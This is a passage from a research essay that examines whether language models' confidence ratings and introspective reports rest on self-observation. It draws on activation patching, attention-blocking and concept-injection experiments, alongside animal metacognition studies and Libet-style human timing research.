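| Short | Rating colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Short | Rating colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Rating colon to the newline | about 21% |
| Short | Newline to the answer | about 20% |
| Long | Rating colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Long | Rating colon to the newline | no effect |
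| Long | All later positions to the newline | 20% |
| Long | All later positions to the answer | 70% |
| Long | All later positions except the newline to the answer | 40% |

Cutting almost any path disturbs a few ratings, so the control's 10 percent serves as the baseline. With the short prompt, the direct path from the newline to the rating colon accounts for roughly another 11 points. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer had the most effect at layers 22 to 28, and from the rating colon to the newline at layers 30 to 36. This order suggests that information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the rating colon.

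With the long prompt, blocking the path from the newline to the rating colon had no effect, although the model was supposed to retrieve its assessment along this path. Kumaran and colleagues point out that more than a hundred tokens separate the two positions in this prompt, so the assessment could travel through those tokens instead. Cutting the newline off from every later position changed 20 percent of the ratings, which supports this explanation.

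But the same intermediate tokens weaken the claim that blocking rules out just-in-time computation. They contain the request and can attend to the answer, so the model could judge the answer while processing the request and pass the result on. Blocking only the rating colon's attention to the answer would not prevent this. When the newline was the only later position that could still attend to the answer, 40 percent of the ratings changed. Some of that may be general disruption, but later tokens could also contribute a sizeable part. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant route rather than the only one, but even that is hard to establish from these numbers for the long prompt.

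### Before the request but after the answer

The evidence for an early assessment is still strong, because steering, patching and swapping all affect the rating when applied at the newline, which comes before the request. The model is therefore not relying entirely on rereading its answer when asked. However, the newline comes after the answer, and the blocking experiments indicate that its information comes from the answer's tokens. Steering, patching and ablation had no effect on the rating when applied at the answer colon.

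The timing rules out the possibility that the model rereads its answer when asked for its confidence, but the model could still have read the answer earlier. A model that processed its finished answer, judged how well it fitted the question, and stored the result would produce the same pattern. The timing argument for self-observation doesn't apply here, because the model produces the answer before it assesses it.

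The rating can still count as limited self-observation, because it depends on a stored assessment that reaches it through the cache. But the model assessed a piece of text, which another reader could also have judged. "Highly likely" may be a true report of a judgement the model had already made without showing anything about how the model came up with the answer.

The design makes this limit more serious, because in the second run the model rates an answer it did not write in that run. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, since the same text produces the same activations whether the model wrote it or read it. That holds only if the preceding text is also the same. The instructions about confidence came before the question in the first run and after the answer in the second. The model gave ratings in both runs, and these correlated at 0.63, so the change of prompt affected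 the ratings. The interventions thus apply to a model reading an answer that the prompt attributes to it.

States that precede an answer do matter in some other tasks, such as when Llama judged whether somebody had prefilled its reply, or when a model can decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave Gemma multiple-choice questions with declining as the fifth option. Steering the model at the last token before the answer changed how often it declined.

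This is weaker evidence against the null result at the answer colon than it looks. The researchers built their vector from trials that differed in how strongly the model preferred a real option to declining. Adding it could therefore make the model less likely to choose "5", the option to decline, without the model using any estimate of its own reliability. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to confidence shifting from declining to the real options, but "confidence" here means the probability of choosing each option, so their analysis doesn't rule out this explanation.

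A model can also rate its chances of being right before it answers, when it has no answer to read. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared these ratings with ratings given after the answer. The later ratings matched accuracy more closely and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics. Much of the information in a model's ratings may therefore come from how hard the question looks.

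### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists and neuroscientists have a related dispute about where confidence comes from, and its terms are useful for discussing both Google DeepMind's confidence studies and the criticisms of them. In 2017, Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw distinguished between first-order and second-order accounts. On a first-order account, one signal produces both the choice and the confidence in it. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate signal that evaluates the choice. The distinction is like the one between recall and recognition, since people sometimes come up with a name and then recognise that it is wrong.

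For a language model, the obvious first-order signal is the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarised these probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the value for the first token. Together the six explained 10 percent of the variance in the model's ratings. To measure what the stored activations add, they calculated

unique share = R²(activations and probabilities) − R²(probabilities alone)

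where R² is the share of the variance in ratings that a linear model can predict on trials it was not fitted to. At the newline, the activations explained a further 38 percent.

This counts against the view that ratings only restate token probabilities, but the model may not use all of that 38 percent. The figure comes from layer 40, while interventions at the newline worked best around layer 25. The researchers could also decode the rating from the token after the newline, where changing the activations had no effect. Another analysis predicted about 75 percent of the variance from the newline and about 20 percent from the answer colon. So some information about the rating is present before the answer, but the rating doesn't seem to depend on it.

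The results favour a second-order account of the confidence that models report, but models also have a first-order signal that they can act on. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models to make simple visual judgements, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the gap between the logits of the two possible answers. Even among equally difficult images, answers with a larger gap were more likely to be correct.

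When the researchers let Qwen 2.5 7B withhold its contrast judgements, it withheld 87.7 percent of them and got 99.95 percent of the rest right. Its decisions were close to those of a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit gaps. They suggest that the logit gap and stated confidence are separate signals at different levels, in which case both accounts could be right about different things.

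The probability a model gives an answer and the confidence it states don't have a fixed relationship. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined how both change over a conversation. In 172 of 200 cases in one test of Qwen2.5-7B, an answer became more likely while the model's stated confidence did not rise. The study found a drop in this model's stated confidence that did not recur in other model families, and in Phi-4 stated confidence rose.

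### Catching wrong answers

A second-order signal should help a model detect its own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. The prompt began with the question and left out the opening hint used in the earlier study. Gemma labeled 98 percent of its right answers correct, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones.

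AUROC measures how well each signal predicted which mistakes Gemma would catch. It is the chance that a signal correctly ranks a random pair of mistakes, one that Gemma rejected and one that it accepted. Guessing scores 0.5. Token probabilities scored close to that, the confidence Gemma stated earlier scored about 0.7, and activations at the newline scored 0.96.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that a purely first-order system can't detect its own errors, because it always picks the answer it considers most likely. That is right when only two answers are possible, but in an open trivia question the most likely answer may have a probability of only 20 percent, and a first-order system could correctly conclude that that answer is probably wrong. The stronger argument is that token probabilities fail to predict *which* mistakes Gemma catches.

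The team repeated the patching experiment with this task, measuring how well the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that accepts both kinds equally often scores zero. Corrupting the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, a recovery of about 74 percent.

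Ablating the newline alone had no effect. Ablating the last token of the answer greatly reduced d′, and at some layers ablating both reduced it further. At layer 27, for example, d′ was 0.82 with only the last answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information, so the newline can support the verdict but isn't needed for it.

The same evaluation works on answers Gemma didn't write. The team had another model produce wrong answers and labelled each one "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31 percent of the plausible ones and 2 percent of the unrelated ones, compared with 59 percent of its own mistakes on the same questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model's own mistakes tend to be the wrong answers it finds most convincing. Still, these results don't suggest that Gemma judges its own answers better than another model's,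 as it might if it could observe how it arrived at them.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested this by putting the same answer in either the model's message or the user's, and changing nothing else. Extra confidence in an answer because it appears in the model's own message would be a bias, triggered by a label that is visible in the text.

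### What the rating follows

Two other results from 2026 make it harder to treat stated confidence as a careful evaluation of the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied cases where two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, were confidently wrong. They focused on cases where replacing the wrong answer with the true one made the model less confident. Removing under 0.6 percent of the network's connections eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the models' preference for high confidence ratings over low ones. The components responsible were mostly in the middle and late layers and acted at the last position of the prompt.

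Zhao and colleagues trace inflated confidence to the point where the model gives its rating rather than to the newline. Both findings can hold if the newline supplies an assessment that later components exaggerate. The tests of individual components changed activations only at the last position, so they can't show whether those components depend on something stored earlier.

Kumaran (2026), who also led the cached-retrieval study, presents the more serious challenge in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, activations just after the answer predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the prompt had not yet mentioned it. The same activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about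 0.66.

Kumaran also took the stated ratings of four models and removed the part that a confidence measure based on token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49.

The second-order account relies on that remainder because a first-order signal can't explain it. If the remainder contains little information about whether the answer is right, the earlier study was too generous in calling it a "richer evaluation of question–answer fit". The stored state looks more like a readiness to stand by the answer. A model could report that state accurately and still be poor at judging whether its answer was correct.

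## Timing experiments on people and animals

An animal that hesitates over a hard problem and then declines it may be reacting to its own hesitation, which a bystander could also see. The first report of self-monitoring in a nonhuman species, published in 1995, did not rule this out. A dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, and it could press a third to swap a hard trial for an easy one. It used the third paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz. But it also visibly hesitated over those tones, so it might have learned to press the third paddle whenever it hesitated.

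### Monkeys that choose before the test

In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton dealt with this problem by changing the order of events. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember*, two monkeys saw a picture on a touchscreen, waited, and then had to pick it out from among other pictures. On two thirds of trials, the monkey could choose to take or decline the test after the wait, before the test pictures appeared. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining always earned a less attractive food pellet. On the other trials the monkey had to take the test.

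The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they were forced to take. When Hampton varied the wait from 12.5 to 200 seconds, they declined the test more often after long waits. In one monkey, the accuracy gap between chosen and forced tests widened as the wait grew. On some trials Hampton showed no picture, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys nearly always declined the test.

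Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), distinguishes private from public ways of judging one's own knowledge. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which gives you an advantage over an observer. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes because of your training, and your friend could have predicted your success about as well. Hampton argues that because animals can't describe how they decided, researchers can infer a private judgement only by ruling out the public ones.

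Making the monkey choose whether to take the test before it sees the pictures excludes some of these cues. The monkey can't waver between pictures it hasn't seen. A strong urge to touch the right picture also can't suppress the urge to decline, because the two responses are never available together. This order doesn't exclude the other cues, so Hampton needed other evidence to address them.

| What the monkey might go by | Does choosing before the test exclude it? | Other evidence against it |
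|---|---|---|
| Hesitation over the test pictures | Yes | Not needed |
| An urge towards one picture that outcompetes declining | Yes | Not needed |
| The length of the wait | No | Chosen tests went better even when every wait was the same |
| Alertness or posture | No | Monkeys declined when no picture had appeared |
| The strength of the memory itself | No | None |

Hampton acknowledges that the evidence about alertness does not rule out another explanation. A monkey might recognise from its posture or general arousal that it is attentive, and have learned that tests go well when it is. To explain the trials in which no picture was shown, this account must also assume that seeing a picture triggers the attentive state. That could be true, and the monkey would then be basing its choice on an inference from bodily evidence.

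Other experiments show how easily a test can lose the advantage of coming early. In one, monkeys bet on their answers after giving them but before learning whether they were right. They bet more on right answers, but they had also taken longer over wrong ones, so they could have based their bets on their speed. In another, apes chose before the final stage of the test, but with the test objects already in view. A choice counts as early only if nothing before it could have provoked revealing behaviour.

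### A fading trace

Crystal (2019) recalls in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* that researchers came to regard Hampton's design as the gold standard. Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote adapted it for rats, which had to classify a noise as short or long but could decline the test before taking it. The rats also declined hard tests more often and did worst on hard tests they couldn't decline. But Crystal later concluded that neither experiment had shown self-monitoring, because J. David Smith and colleagues had produced the same pattern in 2008 with a simulation that had no self-monitoring.

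Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, apply the simulation to Hampton's monkeys. They assume that a picture leaves a memory trace that fades exponentially, while past rewards give declining a constant, modest appeal. If the trace has strength 1 at the start and fades at rate k, the animal declines when

e^(−kt) < c

where t is the time since the picture and c is the appeal of declining. With a fading rate of 0.01 per second and an appeal of 0.3, for example, the animal would decline any test after about 120 seconds. It would take the test after a wait of 100 seconds and refuse it after 200.

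If the trace also varies in strength from trial to trial, the same rule produces the accuracy gap. Suppose the test has four pictures, and the trace is strong in 90 percent of trials after a short wait and in 50 percent after a long one. The animal always answers correctly when the trace is strong, and when it is weak the animal guesses and is right a quarter of the time. It is then right on 92.5 percent of forced tests after the short wait and 62.5 percent after the long one. An animal that declines whenever the trace is weak gets all of its chosen tests right after either wait, so the gap between chosen and forced tests grows from 7.5 to 37.5 points. The rule also fits the trials without a picture, because the latest trace would come from the previous trial and would have faded almost completely.

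Crystal and Foote conclude that the monkeys may be responding to a weak memory without knowing that it is weak. They reject the reply that a memory trace is at least internal, because every representation is internal, including those an animal uses to do the matching task.

The simulation fits Hampton's experiment less well than the dolphin experiment. It selects the strongest of several available responses, but Hampton's monkeys chose between two symbols, neither of which showed the remembered picture. The strength of their memory therefore had to influence a choice about a test that had not yet appeared. The monkeys could have learned this connection through reward. Even then, their choice would depend on the memory without behaviour as an intermediate step, so it would count as self-observation in the weaker sense, though not by Lindsey's fourth criterion.

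### Carruthers on what the monkey needs to think

Peter Carruthers, who holds that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, argued in 2008 that the results of the animal experiments can be explained without thoughts about thoughts. On his account, beliefs and desires about the world, which vary in strength, are enough to explain them. A monkey can be more or less inclined to believe that a certain picture appeared, and act on that, without believing anything about its own mind.

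Carruthers explains this for memory tests in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*. The monkey tries to call up an image of the picture, takes the test if a vivid enough image comes, and otherwise declines. Both the question it asks itself ("What was there?") and the answer are about the screen. A person might explain the same strategy by saying "If I could recall the picture, I took the test", which mentions a mental state. But Carruthers thinks this describes the strategy from outside, and that a person could follow it without thinking about recall.

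In this explanation, the monkey does use private information. The process also takes more than a simple habit, because the monkey has to direct its attention to hold or retrieve the image. But Carruthers denies that anything in this process is *about* the monkey's memory.

Carruthers predicted from this that people who have difficulty thinking about mental states should still opt out of hard trials sensibly, even if their explicit judgements of their own certainty are poor. *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) reports a test of the prediction by Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers and Williams themselves. Autistic and non-autistic adults did a task modelled on the animal experiments and also rated their confidence in words. The autistic adults opted out as well as the others but rated their confidence less accurately. In both groups, performance on the two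 tasks was almost uncorrelated.

The result is good evidence that opting out sensibly doesn't depend on the ability people use to state their confidence. Carruthers and Williams concede that there might be two separate kinds of self-monitoring, so the result can't show that opting out involves none. The task also tested perceptual uncertainty and let participants withdraw during the trial, so it is only indirect evidence about monkeys that decide before a memory test whether to take it. For the perceptual tasks, Carruthers and Williams propose that animals imagine each available response, foresee that it will probably fail, and feel averse to it. The animals would then be appraising risk, which doesn't require thinking about uncertainty.

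Later experiments have confirmed the behaviour. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, cites several studies in which rhesus monkeys declined more often after long waits or when there was no picture to remember. In 2009 Hampton concluded "only tentatively" that the monkeys introspect, and Hampton (2019) still writes that some of this behaviour "appears to be based on introspection of private mental states". The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call a choice that depends on the strength of a memory.

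Singh and colleagues see a precedent here for the dispute over language models, and say that progress with animals eventually required neural as well as behavioural evidence. They cite a 2008 study in which Adam Kepecs and colleagues recorded from single neurons while rats sorted mixtures of odours into two categories. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, fired in the pattern predicted by a mathematical measure of confidence. In a version with delayed rewards, the rats also waited longer when that measure was high. But the measure was computed from the quality of the evidence for the choice, and Carruthers could count that quality as information about the odour. The recordings therefore located a confidence signal but didn't settle whether it represents the rat's own state.

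The timing in Hampton's experiment ruled out the monkeys' outward behaviour as evidence, but not private cues such as arousal, a vivid image or a fading memory trace. The later dispute is about those private cues, which would have remained even if the monkeys had chosen earlier.

### When people say they decided

Researchers can ask people when a mental event occurred. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues did this in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (1983). Participants flexed a hand whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light that circled a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move.

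On average, participants judged that they first wanted to move about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. Scalp electrodes recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, the readiness potential, that began about 550 milliseconds before movements that participants had not planned in advance. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing an action before the person is aware of wanting to perform it.

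This argument depends on two times, but an instrument measured only one of them. The other came from participants' reports, which Libet knew could be inaccurate. He had participants use the same clock to time a weak pulse to the skin, found that they placed it about 50 milliseconds too early, and suggested moving the reported time of the wish to about 150 milliseconds before the movement. This correction assumes that the reports have a constant error and that participants notice the wish when it arises and read the clock, as they would for a pulse.

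William Banks and Eve Isham tested this assumption in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* (2009). Participants pressed a button and reported when they had decided to. A beep sounded 5 to 60 milliseconds after the press, suggesting that the press had happened later than it had. The later the beep, the later participants placed their decision. At every delay except the shortest, they placed it after their muscles had begun to move, so those reports could not have been accurate observations of the decision that led to the movement.

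In a second experiment, participants watched their hand on video. When Banks and Isham delayed the picture by 120 milliseconds, the reported time of the decision shifted 44 milliseconds later. They concluded that people largely infer when they made a decision from the apparent time of the action, and that perception of any earlier brain event has at most a small influence.

The direction of these effects is convincing, but the effects are weaker evidence for so broad a claim. The delayed video moved the report by only 37 percent of the delay. Participants could also feel their hand, so the action may not have seemed a full 120 milliseconds late, but the report may also have drawn on other information, possibly including some trace of the decision. A tone can also distort the judged time of something that a person does observe. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues showed that when a voluntary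 key press produces a tone a quarter of a second later, people judge the press to have happened about 15 milliseconds later than they otherwise would. A beep might shift the judged time of an observed decision in a similar way. The experiments do rule out that the report simply records a moment fixed before the action.

*Manipulating the Experienced Onset of Intention after Action Execution* (2007), by Hakwan Lau and colleagues, reports a similar result from brain stimulation. The researchers applied a magnetic pulse over the presupplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing voluntary movements, either immediately after a movement or 200 milliseconds later. Participants then judged that their intention came earlier, and the movement later, than they did without effective stimulation. The effect depended on the location and timing of the pulse and did not extend to judgements about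 a stimulus in another modality, so general distraction is an unlikely explanation.

Lau and colleagues suggest that the brain estimates the time of an intention by combining several noisy signals, some of which arise after the action. A critic could reply that the pulse altered the memory of the intention, not the original experience. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in *Time and the Observer* (1992) that over such short intervals nothing could distinguish an experience altered as it formed from one altered in memory straight afterwards. Either way, Libet's method records only the time people report afterwards.

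In *The Timing of the Conscious Intention to Move*, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett (2008) estimated when people first intend to move without asking them for a time. They played tones at random while participants made spontaneous finger movements. Participants were to cancel a movement if they already intended it when a tone sounded, and otherwise to ignore the tone. From the tones that failed to stop a movement, Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated that the intention was present about 1.4 seconds before the movement, roughly seven times as early as Libet's participants had reported. The tone may have made people look for an intention that they would otherwise not have noticed, so this isn't necessarily the true time either. But careless clock reading can't easily explain a gap of more than a second.

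A reported time can therefore be a product of interpretation, in which case it is not independent evidence that the subject observed anything. Hampton's argument avoids this problem because the experimenter, not the monkey, fixed when the choice took place. The position of a "Yes" in a language model's reply also avoids it, but the model's statement that it noticed the injected thought at once does not.

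### A thought just before an event

Libet used the order of events as evidence about the mind, and Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people do the same when they judge whether they caused something. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), they argued that people feel they have willed an event when a thought comes shortly before it and fits it, and there is no other obvious cause. On this view, the feeling is a conclusion drawn from these signs, so it can be wrong.

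The experiment used a setup like a Ouija board. A participant and a second person, secretly working with the experimenters, rested their hands on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a screen full of small objects, stopping about every 30 seconds. The participant heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On some trials, the accomplice was told to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

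After each stop, participants rated how much they had intended it rather than let it happen. Their ratings were higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. The accomplice had produced the stop in all four cases, so changing only the timing of the thought changed how much participants believed they had intended the stop.

Hearing "swan" may have made participants steer towards the swan, in which case the higher ratings would be partly correct. Wegner and Wheatley checked trials where the accomplice did not force a stop and found that the cursor did not end up noticeably closer to objects the participant had just heard named. That makes the explanation less likely, but participants could still have relaxed their hands slightly when the cursor was already approaching the named object.

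The ratings also allow a more modest interpretation than the theory's. They averaged near the middle of the scale, so participants were not confidently claiming stops that someone else had made. Participants had a hand on the board and were supposed to share control of it, and an experimenter asked them how much of the result was theirs. A person with so little to go on may reasonably use the timing of a thought as a clue. Bem would have expected this, since he held that people infer their states when inner cues are weak.

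In *When Consciousness Matters* (2002), the philosopher Eddy Nahmias objected to Wegner's broader conclusion from such cases that the experience of conscious will is an illusion. Errors in an unusual set-up show that the experience of acting can be mistaken, but not that it usually is, or that people have no other information about their ordinary actions. A person alone who picks up a cup has planned the movement and feels the arm carry it out. Wegner and Wheatley's experiment deliberately made those sources of information uninformative.

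The experiment still matters for arguments based on the order of events, because a thought that comes before an event can lead a person to sincerely claim the event as their own doing, even though the thought did not cause it. In Lindsey's prefill experiment, Claude may similarly have taken an active thought of "bread" before the word appeared as a sign that the word was its own.

### Confidence before and after responding

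If people base their confidence partly on what they have just done, confidence ratings given before a response should be less accurate than ratings given after it. Marta Siedlecka and colleagues tested this in *But I Was So Sure!* (2016). Participants worked on anagrams, then saw a word and said whether it was the solution. Some rated their confidence before seeing the word, some after seeing it but before responding, and some after responding.

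Confidence was related to accuracy in every condition, so people had some information about their chances of being correct before they responded. But the relation was weaker when they rated their confidence before responding. This is unsurprising for participants who had not yet seen the word, because they could only rate how well they had solved the anagram. The more useful comparison is between participants who rated after seeing the word but before responding, and those who rated after responding. Both groups had seen the same word, so they differed only in whether they had already responded.

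People who rate their confidence after responding also have more time to think, and they often realise that an answer is wrong just after giving it. Their ratings may be more accurate because they kept examining the word, even if responding itself contributed nothing. Asking for a rating first may also change how someone reaches the answer. Comparing the two orders can't separate these explanations from an effect of responding.

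Stephen Fleming and colleagues (2015) intervened directly on the motor system in *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*. Participants made a visual judgement, responded with one of two actions, and rated their confidence. The researchers applied single magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, targeting the representation of one of the two actions. When they targeted the action a participant did not choose, confidence in correct answers fell, but the visual judgements were as accurate as before.

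Extra thinking time can't explain this result, since the stimulation changed confidence without changing the decision. A general disturbance is also an unlikely cause, because the effect occurred only when the pulse matched the unchosen response. Information about actions evidently contributes to how sure people feel about what they saw, which is consistent with second-order accounts of confidence.

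The results don't settle whether people infer their confidence from observing their own behaviour. The pulses reduced confidence when they came after the response, which fits the idea that people take their own action into account. But they also reduced it when they came before the response, when there was no completed action to observe. The signal that mattered may have been the brain's preparation for one movement or the other. That signal would be available to a participant asked for a rating before moving, but not to someone watching them.

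## What order in time can and cannot exclude

The timing of a language model's early report rules out only the model's own output as evidence for the report. The report may still rest on private cues, as a monkey's early choice may. But with a model, researchers can run the same text again and get the same internal states, or change one state while keeping the text the same.

### The same text, the same state

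Suppose a user asks a model to name a fruit, and it writes "Mango". In another conversation the user asks the same question, but an experimenter prefills "Mango". The text and the weights determine every activation, so the model is in the same state both times, apart from small rounding differences. If the user then asks whether the model chose the word itself, each possible answer must also have the same probability in both conversations.

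A model that disowns a prefilled word therefore can't be relying on a record of who wrote it, and can only go by how well the word fits what it would have written. If the model gives "Mango" a 2 percent chance and then samples it, it will disown the word as often as if someone else had typed it.

This also limits what a correct report can show about memory. Suppose a model forms a plan before it writes a word, and later describes the plan correctly. It may have retrieved the plan from its cache, or it may have worked out again from the text what it would have planned. As a simplification, let c be the cached plan, r the plan worked out again, and w the weight that the report gives to the cache:

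report = w·c + (1 − w)·r

In an unmodified run, c equals r, so the report is the same whatever w is. Showing that the plan existed before the word doesn't help to find w, because the plan came first in either case. To find w, an experimenter has to replace c with a different value c′ and leave the text unchanged. The report then changes by w(c′ − c).

Asvin G. and Lindsey did something like this when they swapped the cached request behind a finished answer. But a value of w measured this way describes the altered run, in which the cache and the text disagree. A network that relies on its cache when the two agree might rely more on the text when they conflict.

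Even when a conversation contains no relevant output, a model's accurate report may not come from observing its own states. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat or fridge to buy. Each person cared about five features to different degrees, which the researchers set at random. The training examples showed only the choices. In new conversations, GPT-4o's statements about how much each feature mattered had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the features influenced its choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original model, so common sense doesn't explain the result. But the training may also have stored facts about how much each feature mattered, and asking for the report earlier couldn't show whether the model was recalling those facts or observing its decisions.

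### Labels that the text gives away

If the text determines the activations, it also determines any label that researchers compute from them. Ji-An and colleagues asked Llama to predict such labels. They ran short accounts of everyday acts through the model, such as telling a crying baby that one loved or hated her. They scored the activations along a chosen direction and labeled each account by which of two groups its score fell into. Llama then received a series of labeled accounts and had to label a new one. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence of introspection.

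Singh and colleagues matched the model's results with a simple classifier. Its only input was the average of the numerical codes that the model assigns to words before its first layer processes them. The task therefore doesn't require access to any layer's activations.

Shuffling the moral labels before computing a direction from them all but eliminated Llama's success. A model that could monitor its activations along any direction should still have succeeded, so this is evidence against a general ability to read any part of its own state. It is weaker evidence against an ability to read the states that the model uses, because the rest of the network may not depend on an arbitrary direction.

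Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied conflicts between what a model learned in training and what its prompt says. For example, the model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, but the prompt supplies evidence for Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the layers favoured each answer, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B predicted the group for the true answer correctly 46 percent of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 48 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes for only two words, such as "France" and "Rome". These were right 50 and 57 percent of the time, although their input included neither the rest of the prompt nor any sign that it contained a conflict.

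The classifiers used 450 examples, while the models were given only 30, so the comparison is uneven. It still shows that the words alone contain enough information to explain the models' success.

In a further test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a vector for the false answer, and the model's predictions shifted to match. An intervention normally changes a state independently of the text, but this one may also have changed how the model represented the word "Rome". Singh and colleagues point out that a model guessing from the words would then change its guess without observing any conflict. An intervention can help only if it changes the state in question without changing how the model understands its input.

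### Reading a word before writing it

Before a model samples its first token, its layers already favour some words over others, so it could react to a word it has not yet written. Suppose an experimenter injects *ocean* and asks whether the model detects a thought. At the last position of the prompt, the middle layers favour "ocean" as the next word. Higher layers respond to the mismatch between "ocean" and a yes-or-no question by raising the score for "Yes". Although "Yes" is the first word of the output, the model has inferred it from an unwritten word, as a reader could have from a written one.

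Something similar could explain the results of an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict facts about their own answers. One question was what the second letter of the model's answer would be if it had to name the next country in a list. Each model predicted its own answers better than another model with the same evidence did. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model could succeed by self-simulation, working out the country internally and reading off its second letter. An outsider can't get the country from the prompt this way, but Singh and colleagues argue that self-simulation doesn't require the model to represent any of its states *as* states.

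There is a good case for calling this self-observation, because the unspoken word never becomes text and so nobody else in the conversation can use it. It also contains more information than a written token, since a vector can favour several words to different degrees. A person who notices they are about to call a friend by the wrong name, and stops, has likewise learned something about themselves that the friend doesn't know.

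The objection is that a model reading its own unspoken word makes the same inference as one reading its output, only from internal evidence. Carruthers would describe this as interpreting inner speech. Like a word in the output, the unspoken word is an effect of the injected state, so reading it is still an indirect way of learning about that state.

Both sides are right about different parts of the model's report. If self-observation requires only an internal route from the state to the report, the model observes its inclination to say "ocean", and its claim that someone injected a thought is an inference from that inclination.

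The architecture limits which unspoken words a model can use, because information in one layer can reach only higher layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found an unspoken "yes" in Qwen-32B that peaked so near the top that no more than six layers could use it, either at that position or at any later one. This "yes" could therefore have little effect on the model's next words, far less than a word the model already favoured halfway up.

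Some internal states do not represent upcoming words. In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Some layers represented that word while the models wrote the sentence. The representation was weaker, but still above the normal level, when the models were told *not* to think about the word. A correct report of such a thought would be harder to explain as reading an upcoming word, because the given sentence already determined what the model would write next. Lindsey measured activations in this experiment but did not ask the models for a report.

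### Two kinds of "before"

A transformer's activations form a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, either within a column or into later columns, until the model samples a token, which enters at the bottom of the next column.

A cause inside the network must sit in a lower layer than its effect, even when it comes many tokens earlier. In the confidence experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, layer 40 activations at the newline after the answer predicted much of the model's rating, while steering at the rating colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. The newline's layer 40 activations can't have affected the colon's activations at those lower layers. The same rule provides a check on experiments with fixed text. For example, adding a vector at layers 21 to 42 should not change the activations that enter layer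 21 at any position.

Order can exclude a route in this way, but it can't show that information took a route that remains possible. Two different flows could produce the same sequence of peaks:

- answer → newline, layer 25 → rating colon, layer 32
- answer → newline, layer 25; and separately, answer → instructions, layer 28 → rating colon, layer 32

In both flows, researchers could decode an assessment at the newline before they could decode it at the colon. In the flow with a separate path, the newline's assessment doesn't affect the rating. Steering the newline can't show which flow produces an ordinary rating.

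Attention blocking tests whether information takes a particular path. If blocking attention from the colon to the newline changes the rating more than a control block does, the model was using the direct path. If the rating doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because information may travel through the tokens in between, as in the long confidence prompt. It can also take the direct path in layers that aren't blocked, and Kumaran and colleagues blocked only 12 consecutive layers at a time in their short prompt.

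Knowing that a position affects the answer also doesn't establish its role. The newline might carry the assessment, or it might only strengthen or weaken an assessment that travels by another path. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, they recommend path patching, in which a change can affect only one chosen component further along. If the newline only strengthens or weakens the assessment, there will also be a direct path from the answer to the rating.

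### What a patch can hide

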